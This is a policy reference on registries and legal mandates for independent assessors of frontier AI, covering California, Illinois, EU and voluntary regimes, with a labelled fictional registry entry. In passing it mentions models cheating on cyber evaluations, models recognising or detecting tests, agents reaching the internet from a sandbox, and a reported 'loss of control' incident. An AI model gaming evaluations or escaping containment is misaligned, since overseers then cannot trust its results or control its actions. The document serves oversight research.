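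The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes guidelines for testing whether chemicals are dangerous. Before it adopts a method, laboratories have to show that the method is relevant to the harm being tested for and that it is reliable, which includes getting similar results in different laboratories. Under a 1981 agreement, member countries accept one another's results if the laboratory followed the guideline and the rules of good laboratory practice, so a company doesn't have to repeat the same animal test in every country.

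A guideline also states a method's limits. The one for testing skin irritation on laboratory-grown human skin, for example, states that the method's validation did not cover gases and aerosols. It also lists reference chemicals that a laboratory new to the method must classify correctly before using it for regulatory work. This is an inexpensive way to check whether a laboratory can use a method, and an organiser could test AI assessors the same way, using frozen models whose hidden abilities the organiser knows.

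The OECD also removes methods. In 2002 it deleted Test Guideline 401, which estimated the dose of a chemical that would kill half the animals that swallowed it, because better methods needed fewer animals. Regulators could still use existing results from the test. In June 2025 the OECD published more than 50 new, updated or corrected guidelines.

Validating a new chemical test often takes years, which is tolerable because a chemical's toxicity doesn't change in that time. AI systems may change before a method for assessing them is validated, so a registry would have to list the method provisionally, with the evidence gathered so far, and let users decide whether that evidence is enough.

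### The PIP implants

Under European rules, companies called notified bodies check medical devices before they go on sale. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body for breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants.

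TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. A registry would not have exposed it, since TÜV Rheinland was on the official list and had the authority to do this work. The list did not show how TÜV Rheinland gathered its evidence. American regulators had inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and warned the company about its manufacturing, but European patients had no convenient place to find that warning alongside the certificate.

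In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old medical device rules to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. French appeal courts held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, after years of litigation. EU law now requires surprise audits at least once every five years. Since May 2026 it has also required companies and notified bodies to use much of EUDAMED, a central database of devices and certificates.

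An AI developer could deceive an assessor by choosing which logs to hand over. A registry entry should therefore show whether the assessor drew its own samples and whether it could visit without notice.

### An entry format for each list

The three formats below are original to this reference and draw on California's laws and the older registries. No authority has adopted them, and every name, date and number in the example is invented. The example describes an assessor that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, one of its methods, and a tool that searches the assessor's logs for cheating.

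**Assessor**

| Field | Fictional entry | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| Name and status | Harrow Point Labs, A-017; active from 3 February 2028 to 2 February 2029 | NIST |
| Accredited for | Testing cyberattack skill on simulated networks of up to 20 machines | FedRAMP |
| Not accredited for | Biology, industrial control systems, advice on releasing a model | OECD |
| Blind tests | November 2027: found 2 of 3 planted cases of cheating, failed. January 2028: found all 3, passed | OECD |
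| Income and support | 40% from developers, including $400,000 in computing credits from Developer B; largest donor owns shares in Developer A | SB 813 |
| Staff conflicts | One of nine testers left Developer B in June 2027 and takes no part in its assessments | AB 1405 |
| How it gathers evidence | Drew its own samples in four of six assessments; no unannounced visits | PIP |
| Past work | Six reports, one with a disputed redaction | FedRAMP |
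| Complaints and sanctions | One complaint upheld, about a late disclosure; no suspensions | AB 1405 and SB 813 |
| Linked entries | Method M-042, tool T-108 | FedRAMP |

**Method**

| Field | Fictional entry | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| Name and status | Small Network Intrusion, M-042, version 4.2; active. Version 4.1 is historical | NIST |
| Claim it can support | A model can't break into a small office network without human help | OECD |
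| Claims it can't support | Any claim about alert defenders or real-world damage | OECD |
| Evidence of validity | Two laboratories tested one frozen model and obtained 58% and 61% | OECD |
| Minimum effort | 150 staff-hours of elicitation and ten attempts at each task | AB 1405 |
| Who has seen the tasks | Developer A saw 10 of 50 in April 2028; the keeper replaced them in May | No older registry |
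| Expires when | Any model solves more than 80% of the hardest quarter | NIST |

**Tool**

| Field | Fictional entry | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Tallow, T-108, version 3.1, with a fixed grading model and prompt | NIST |
| Job | Finding runs in which a model cheated on a cyber task | OECD |
| Evidence that it works | Found 59 of 59 known cases of cheating | OECD |
| Status | Restricted since 9 May 2028, because it misses answers copied from shared folders | NIST |
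| Reports affected | Four. Assessors have rechecked three and changed one conclusion | FedRAMP |
| Repair | Version 3.2 is provisional; people must also read every run that used a shared folder | NIST |
| Who maintains it | A nonprofit; two contributors work for Developer B | SB 813 |

Tallow's entry shows why the lists need to be linked. The tool passed its original check, but none of the 59 cases involved a shared folder. An insurer that searched only for Harrow Point Labs would find an active accreditation and a passed blind test. If it followed the link to Tallow, it would also learn that one report still needed checking.

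### Suspending and removing entries

AB 1405 requires notice before a removal, which is fair to an auditor whose business depends on its entry. But if a sandbox is letting agents reach the internet, other assessors need a warning the same day. The registry's keeper could mark such a tool as suspended immediately and decide within, say, 30 days whether to restore, restrict or remove it. It should publish the reason, unless the details would help an attacker before the fault is fixed.

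The reason an entry is removed determines what happens to earlier reports. A cyber test that is too easy for today's models may still have given a sound result for an older model, so its entry becomes historical and the old reports stand. If the answer key was wrong from the start, the keeper revokes the entry, and every report that relied on it needs to be reviewed. An assessor caught inventing results would create the most work, because its real findings would be hard to tell from the invented ones.

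Removed entries have to stay visible. Suppose a buyer in 2032 finds an audit report from 2030 but no entry for the auditor. The buyer can't tell whether the auditor retired or the state struck it off for fraud. AB 1405 requires the agency to keep misconduct reports for ten years after an auditor leaves the registry, but doesn't require it to show the public why the auditor left. The agency could probably add this by regulation.

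### Objections

**Customers will treat a listing as an endorsement.** California's law makes this more likely. An auditor must display its registration number on all advertising for covered audits, but the statement that the state doesn't endorse the auditor only has to appear on the agency's website. Many customers will see only the official number. A registry can reduce the problem by requiring advertisements to state the scope next to the number and link to the full entry. It also has to publish unflattering facts, such as the blind test that Harrow Point Labs failed, because customers have little reason to read an entry that consists of the auditor's own description. Some customers still won't read the entries, but insurers and officials who check them as part of their job can use this information.

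Developers may also train their models to pass the listed tests. This is a good reason to keep tasks secret, but a weaker reason to hide which methods exist. The public entry can describe what a method measures and how well it works, while the keeper stores the tasks and regularly replaces some. Assessors can also compare a model's scores on old and new tasks. If a model solves 80 of 100 old tasks and 55 of 100 new ones, the difference is 25 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12.5 points. The new tasks might be harder, so the assessor should give both sets to an older model that could not have trained on either. If the older model does equally well on both, the newer model probably trained on the old tasks. This comparison works less well for tests of behaviour, because a model may learn to recognise the style of a test without having seen the exact scenario.

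**Established assessors may use the registry to keep out competitors.** Its cost, for example, could exclude small assessors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the programme, under a July 2025 version of the bill, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors shared that cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. Accenture could easily pay that, but a nonprofit with three employees might not be able to. The agency could charge small assessors less, and the state could pay part of the cost.

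Requiring past work is a harder barrier, because a newcomer has no reports to list. A blind test open to anyone who can run it safely would let a newcomer show its skill before it has a client. The registry could then list it as provisional and let it work alongside an established assessor. Competitors should not decide on its application, and the keeper should have a deadline for answering, because delays protect listed assessors from competition. The criteria also need protection from conflicts of interest. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the technology well but work for the companies that IVOs will assess.

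Finally, **entries could reveal dangerous information**. AB 1405 lets auditors redact trade secrets from the operating procedure they file, but doesn't mention redactions for public safety. SB 813 lets IVOs redact to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. A biology assessor could write its procedure in general terms and leave out the laboratory steps, but the agency should not have to rely on that. The agency could ask the legislature to copy the wording from SB 813.

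The safest arrangement is a public entry with a sealed annex. For a biological test, the public entry would give the test's claim, version, evidence of validity and limits, while the annex would contain the questions and answers. The accreditation body could inspect the annex at the assessor's premises, so that the registry never held a copy. Even the public entry could help a thief choose a target, because it would show which small organisations test the most dangerous abilities. The registry's keeper should therefore not publish who has access to an unreleased model until that access has ended.

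## Laws that require an outside assessment

A registry helps a developer find a competent assessor but does not require the developer to hire one. California's AB 1405 and SB 813 regulate who may assess, but neither requires an AI company to obtain an audit before doing business in the state, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. SB 53 doesn't require one either. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "very light-touch approach", under which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk but the state sets no particular standard for the explanation.

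Illinois has done the reverse. It requires the largest developers to have an audit every year, but it keeps no list of auditors.

### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an audit only of companies that have both trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very dangerous model but $400 million in revenue would not need an audit, nor would a richer company that reached the frontier without crossing the computing threshold.

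The auditor checks whether the developer complied with section 10 of the Act, which contains most of the developer's duties. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally. The audit does not have to cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

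The audit mostly checks whether the company kept its own promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for biological risk before release, then gives its model a multiple-choice virology quiz. The auditor could find that the company complied, even though the quiz is poor evidence of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A clause in Section 10 could lead an auditor to look further, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. If a developer has stated that its model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon, a conscientious auditor would ask what evidence the developer had for saying so, though a less conscientious one could just confirm that a file of test results exists.

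The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. No public body checks whether auditors meet this requirement. An accounting firm that had once contracted two former METR researchers could argue that it qualifies. The Act also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing that has no settled meaning for frontier AI.

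The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire for this audit, but OpenAI could, because the Act does not cover a rival's stake in the auditor. The Act also has no rule on recent employment or job talks, though the audit report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on the audit.

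The developer has to give the auditor all the materials that are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor who wanted either would have to argue that "materials" covers it or write it into the contract.

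The report states whether the developer "substantially complied", describes material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. It also gives the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor saw and the names of those involved. It does not have to state a level of assurance, so readers would have to judge from the methods how thorough the audit was.

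Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy. This is a serious weakness, because nobody outside the developer and its auditor could tell if a redaction was excessive.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. If that is right, a company that skipped its first audit would risk a fine of about what the audit would have cost. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so an honest audit can produce evidence for fining the auditor's client. The client therefore has a reason to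 look for a lenient auditor and to write a vaguer framework next time. An unfavourable report does not stop the company from releasing a model.

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the thresholds, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If the first audits cover all of 2028, the public will not see them before 2029.

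### External evaluators under the EU's Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act does not require an outsider to do the evaluation, but the European Commission's Code of Practice does for developers that sign it.

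Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory has its own staff evaluate the model and brings in independent external evaluators for each systemic risk as part of its pre-release assessment. An evaluator is adequately qualified if it has both significant expertise in the risk and experience evaluating models, has suitable information security, and has agreed to protect confidential business information. A virologist who had never tested a model, for example, would not qualify alone.

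A signatory need not use external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick tests, and nothing known about its design, abilities or safeguards may suggest a greater risk. This exemption spares assessors from repeating work on minor models, but it relies on the developer's own comparison and on tests in which a model might detect that it is being tested.

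In the second case, the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer may then go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Illinois has no such exemption, so a developer that found no competent auditor there would have to hire an incompetent one or break the law. The European rule takes better account of the shortage of assessors, but it also gives developers a reason to search badly, for example by offering low pay and two weeks' access, which would probably attract nobody.

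After release, signatories to the Code also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model falls under the first exemption.

All this binds only signatories, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

### The Commission's own power to evaluate

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself, whether or not the developer signed the Code. It may do so to check compliance when the documents it has requested from the developer are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises on the Act. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including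 its source code.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeated violation.

Unlike the Code and Illinois's law, this arrangement removes the developer's choice of assessor. But it is an investigative power, so it does not guarantee that anyone will examine a particular model before release. The Commission also needs people to carry out the assessments. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, presumably to the scientific panel. They have other duties under the Act and cannot all be experts in the same risk. Four months is too short to judge how readily the Commission will use the power, or how well its experts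 would cope with a developer that contested every request.

### What California's panel recommends

In his order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for advice on making assessment compulsory in California. He had vetoed a tougher AI safety bill two years earlier, and some of that bill's measures were back under consideration, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom presented the expert panel's report on 18 November.

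According to the Governor of California's summary, the report recommends independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. The assessors would be state-licensed IVOs. According to UA.News, they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. This goes well beyond Illinois, where audits are annual and the state may see the report only after the developer has redacted it.

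The state would also write the baseline standards. The September order had asked about a weaker approach. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order proposed verifying developers' frameworks against standards that an IVO considered adequate. An IVO competing for clients would have had a reason to accept undemanding standards. Under the November plan, an IVO could still choose easy tests for a strict standard, so the state would need to check the tests too.

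CalMatters describes three more recommendations on assessors:

- The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that was no longer independent enough or lacked technical expertise.
- The state should consider assigning assessors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.
- A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to assessors would help to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service for AI.

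Assignment would do the most for independence, but the state is only asked to "consider" it. The surcharge is an odd choice because it makes assessment more expensive and spends the money on something else. It would also raise very little for a public cloud. If twelve developers each paid $1 million a year for assessment, a 10% surcharge would bring in $1.2 million. A levy on developers' revenue would raise more without giving them a reason to buy less assessment.

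The plan described in Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* would require a developer to show that it complies. If it could not, a court could bar it from developing models further until it did. A developer would therefore have trouble proving that it complies if its assessor received too few records to reach a conclusion, whereas in Illinois a report full of gaps might have no consequences for the developer. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast and campaigns for the plan, expects legal challenges, including claims that California is regulating beyond its borders.

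None of this is law, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has endorsed independent verification. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, where Democrats hold slightly more than two thirds of the seats. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends.

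A law passed quickly could require developers to have a licensed assessor before anyone holds a licence. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to write the criteria for IVOs, and it then has to examine applicants. If a special session ended in March, the requirement could take effect in June. A bill could avoid this problem by starting the requirement a fixed time after the state has licensed, say, three IVOs for each type of risk.

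### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts it with Illinois's law on this point. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, it relies on developers to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents.

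The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the bill has supporters in both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, backs it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called in September for a committee vote. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backs the bill. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

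The Illinois Act allows a developer to comply by following federal rules instead, but only if the state finds that those rules meet several conditions, including that they require independent outside audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law that let developers test their own models instead of requiring outside audits would not qualify, so Illinois's audit requirement would still apply unless Congress expressly overrode it.

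### The duties side by side

| Regime | Who is covered | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Whether the company followed its framework and its other section 10 duties | An auditor the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
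| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The model, for each systemic risk | Qualified outsiders the developer finds | Before release, with two exemptions | The developer loses its simplest way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| EU AI Act | Any developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market | Compliance or systemic risk | The Commission or experts it appoints | When the Commission decides, since August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
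| California's recommendations | Developers of the largest models | Compliance with state standards | A licensed IVO, perhaps assigned by the state | Throughout training and use | A court could halt further development; not yet law |
| New York RAISE Act | No duty to have an outside assessment | – | – | – | – |

The regimes in the table call for two kinds of work. Illinois requires an audit of a company's conduct, while the EU's Code requires tests of a model. A firm skilled at tracing approvals through a company's records may be unable to test how well a model answers questions about viruses. One assessment could supply evidence for several regimes, but only if the assessors plan it for that purpose.

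A shared registry could serve all of these laws if each entry stated the kind of work and the type of risk it covered. An Illinois developer could cite an entry as evidence of its auditor's competence, and the Attorney General could ask why a developer had chosen an unknown firm over six accredited ones. California could attach its IVO licences to the same entries.

The registry would be especially useful in Europe because of the exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator. If it listed, for example, four accredited biology assessors and the months each was free, the AI Office could check whether a developer had made a serious effort to find one. None of the older registries in the previous section records availability.

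Illinois will also publish a list of large developers, which California's registry lacks. From January 2027, these developers must file a yearly statement with the state that names their main owners. Linking that list to the assessors' entries would let the public see which developers have no current audit and whether an auditor and its client share an owner.

No authority currently has to accept another's list. But recognition between Illinois and California would be easier than usual because their laws share so much wording. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public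 Radio that an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one.

### The argument over compulsion

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies will treat testing as a performance to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy fears the requirements will produce a different kind of performance, because organisations that commission an assessment only because the law demands it tend to do the minimum, and their assessors find it harder to win the internal support needed for deeper changes.

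Which of them is right depends on what the law requires the assessor to check. Where the developer writes the criteria, as in Illinois, the minimum can be very low, and O'Shaughnessy's fear is well founded. State standards like those California is considering would raise that minimum. Some of his concern would remain, because staff will volunteer less to an assessor they regard as an inspector than to one they asked for help.

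In Gujarat, polluting plants had to be audited by certified auditors, but the resulting reports were unreliable. A mandate guarantees demand for reports but does not ensure that they are accurate. Illinois has repeated Gujarat's arrangement without requiring assessors to be certified. Under the Illinois law, however, other assessors will be able to read and criticise the methods section, whereas the Gujarat reports went only to the plant and the regulator. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists considers this a way to encourage more thorough work. Its effect will depend on how much the developers redact.

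A second objection is that mandates will require more assessors than are available. Wiblin favours compulsion but acknowledges that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes about two person-years. If Illinois covered ten developers and each audit were that large, the audits would take 20 person-years annually, equivalent to the work of more than half of METR's staff. But much of the work would be checking procedures, which experienced auditors from other fields could do alongside a few specialists. Continuous assessment in California would need far more specialists, because each developer would have a permanent team.

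The shortage of assessors is a reason to phase in a mandate rather than to reject one. Assessors have little reason to train 20 people for work that a developer can cancel next year. They would have more reason to do so if the law required assessments from a known date. Illinois allowed 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits. The developers that most need an assessment are also unlikely to volunteer for one, even if more assessors are available.

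Illinois could improve its law before 2028 with fairly small amendments. The state could receive the unredacted report, as California's panel proposes, and the Attorney General could pay a second team to repeat a random part of each audit. Repeating a tenth of each audit would add about two person-years of work if there were ten audits a year.

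## Adoption without a legal duty

The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, and neither California nor New York requires any. Until a law applies, a developer will use an outside assessor only if it expects to gain from the result or lose something by refusing. That incentive could come from a public promise, a lawsuit, an insurer, a customer or the rest of the industry. Most of these currently give a developer a reason to hire an assessor without giving it a reason to choose a good one.

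### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign.

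Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, to have an internal team check the monitoring, and to have a board committee oversee both. It also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This outsider is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is a narrow test. If a company designs a filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests and the assessor confirms that it does, the filter is operating as intended even though one dangerous request in ten still gets through.

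Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Avani Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter terms. *US AI accord* (Business Standard) reports that the document sets no common testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could address much of Desai's objection at one of those meetings by agreeing to use only accredited assessors.

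On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for their board committees to meet by that same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories, already have assessors. Anthropic chose Accenture eleven days before the accord, and METR also has researchers at Anthropic. OpenAI signed its four agreements in November. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in December) have the same year-end deadline, but CNA does not name an assessor for any of them.

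It is unclear how much of this the accord caused. OpenAI cited it when announcing its assessors, and thezvi finds it plausible that the assessors satisfy it. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators 17 days before the accord existed, and ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November announcement. The year-end deadline will be a better test, especially for the four companies that had put less emphasis on outside assessment. A company that misses it risks bad publicity and perhaps a law, since the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps". A company could meet the deadline by paying a consultancy to go through a checklist.

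### Lawsuits and SB 813

Developers now have more reason to fear lawsuits. According to ITPro, California's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. OpenAI also faces a class action over the attack, and Duball notes that Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

SB 813 gives developers some reason to have an audit before anyone sues them. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the developer's audit under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the outcome, according to wording quoted by Mondaq. The developer can tell the court that it paid an outsider to look for problems and fixed what the outsider found. The court may take this as a sign of reasonable care, or decide that the audit was too shallow to matter.

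Earlier drafts offered a safe harbour, which would have been far more valuable to developers. A safe harbour protects a company from certain claims once it has met a stated condition, so a certificate would have provided much of the legal defence. Under the enacted wording, the injured person can still argue that the auditor missed something obvious, so a developer gains more from a thorough audit than from a lenient one. This greatly reduces the risk that a weak certificate would shield a careless company, but it also weakens the incentive to obtain one. Mondaq describes the exact meaning of the enacted phrase as unclear. A court would probably have let a developer mention its audit anyway, so the clause may change little.

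An audit can also create evidence against the company that paid for it, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to commission one. The auditor must keep the report for ten years. If the report lists a fault that the company never repaired, and the fault injures someone, that person's lawyer has written proof that the company knew.

The incentive is weak for a catastrophe, whatever the wording, because a company can't pay more than it owns. For example, a developer with $100 billion in assets and a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would cause expected damage of $1 billion a year, but its expected payment would be at most $100 million. If an assessment led to repairs that halved the risk, society would save an expected $500 million a year, and the developer at most $50 million.

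The law at least reduces the cost of an audit. Mondaq explains that the state must let companies reuse substantially similar work, perhaps including an audit under ISO/IEC 42001, after a check for gaps. The agency will have to be strict about those gaps, since an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover how a model behaves.

### Insurance and AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wants insurers to set premiums partly by how well an agent meets it. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' institute, that combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an examination of security and similar controls that many technology companies already buy from accountants. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter.

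A company that certifies its agent could get cheaper insurance, or insurance it would otherwise be refused. Unlike most of the arrangements considered so far, this one involves a party, the insurer, that loses money when an assessor is too lenient. An auditor in Gujarat, for example, lost nothing when a plant polluted more than the report claimed. But insurance for AI agents is so new that nobody has a long record of claims to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

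Insurers will get that record for ordinary losses. An insurer might have 10,000 customers, each with an AI customer-service agent that has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $50,000 loss, for instance by promising refunds that nobody authorised. The insurer can expect to pay $10 million a year, or $1,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, the yearly total will usually be between $8.6 million and $11.4 million. A few years of claims would show whether certification halves the rate of losses, and if it does, the insurer can take $500 off the premium.

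Ordinary insurance does not work for a catastrophe. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of $100 billion in damage gives an expected loss of $100 million a year. But the true chance could easily be one in 10,000 or one in 100, so the fair premium could be anything from $10 million to $1 billion, and 30 years without a claim would barely narrow the range. The insurer would also need $100 billion available to pay the claim. Even ordinary policies are riskier than they look. If all 10,000 agents run on the same model, one flaw could trigger claims on every policy within a week and cost $500 million.

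Insurers usually exclude catastrophic risks or limit what they pay for them. With a limit of $50 million, an insurer pays the same for a $50 million accident as for a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. American nuclear plants have cover for large accidents, but only because a federal law makes their operators share the cost and caps their total liability.

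The greatest dangers may also arise outside what AIUC-1 certifies. A certificate for an agent on the market would not have covered OpenAI's internal cyber evaluation, where the attack on Hugging Face began. An insurer could still help indirectly by asking the developer of the underlying model for a listed assessor's report before insuring businesses that use the model.

### Buyers who can insist

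A government could refuse to buy AI from any developer that lacks a report from a listed assessor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for a federal framework because it includes third-party audits and a "procurement gate" without stating their prerequisites. One prerequisite would have to be a list of competent assessors, because a purchasing officer can't judge a test of cyberattack skill.

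The car industry shows that buyers can get suppliers to adopt a standard without a law. In 1994 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors published QS-9000, a common quality standard for their suppliers. Chrysler and General Motors then told their direct suppliers to get an outside certificate by 1997, and almost all of them did. A door-handle maker that refused would have gone out of business, because it had few other customers of that size.

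Frontier AI has few sellers and many buyers. A bank that gave up the best coding model because its developer lacked a certificate would mostly help rival banks. The bank would also bear little of the loss from a catastrophe, whereas a carmaker has to recall its cars when a supplier's brakes fail. The buyers with something like a carmaker's power over suppliers are national governments, particularly their defence ministries, and the large cloud companies through which many businesses rent models. Some of those cloud companies develop frontier models themselves and may not want to set a precedent by requiring certificates.

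A buyer doesn't need to know anything about assessors if the certificate it asks for can come only from approved ones. HITRUST, a private scheme for protecting health data in the United States, works this way. It accepts validated assessments only from firms it has approved and trained, according to HIPAA Path's *Authorized External Assessor*. Federal health privacy law does not require the scheme. The same firms also guide companies through the process, which is a conflict of interest that an AI scheme should avoid.

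Mondaq advises investors to ask whether a company has had a covered audit, what the auditor found and whether the company fixed any problems. Investors who ask this before a share sale can lower the price a developer gets, but they will worry mainly about the company's own losses.

### Agreements among developers and among states

A developer that waits three weeks for an assessor may lose customers to one that doesn't, but it loses little if every developer waits. The Frontier Model Forum could therefore make a listed assessor's report a condition of membership. In 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the rule would cover two companies that did not sign the accord, but it would not cover xAI or Nvidia.

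The Forum could also write a common contract for assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each of its four assessors. The Forum could start from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. But six large companies might agree on terms that suit them all, leaving a nonprofit with 35 employees no alternative. Because the companies are competitors, fixing the terms they offer to small contractors could also violate antitrust law.

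The chemical industry's experience is discouraging. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American manufacturers adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had not improved their environmental performance any faster than other companies, and argued that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A Forum rule would need at least expulsion as a sanction, and the Forum would have to be willing to expel a company that helps to fund it.

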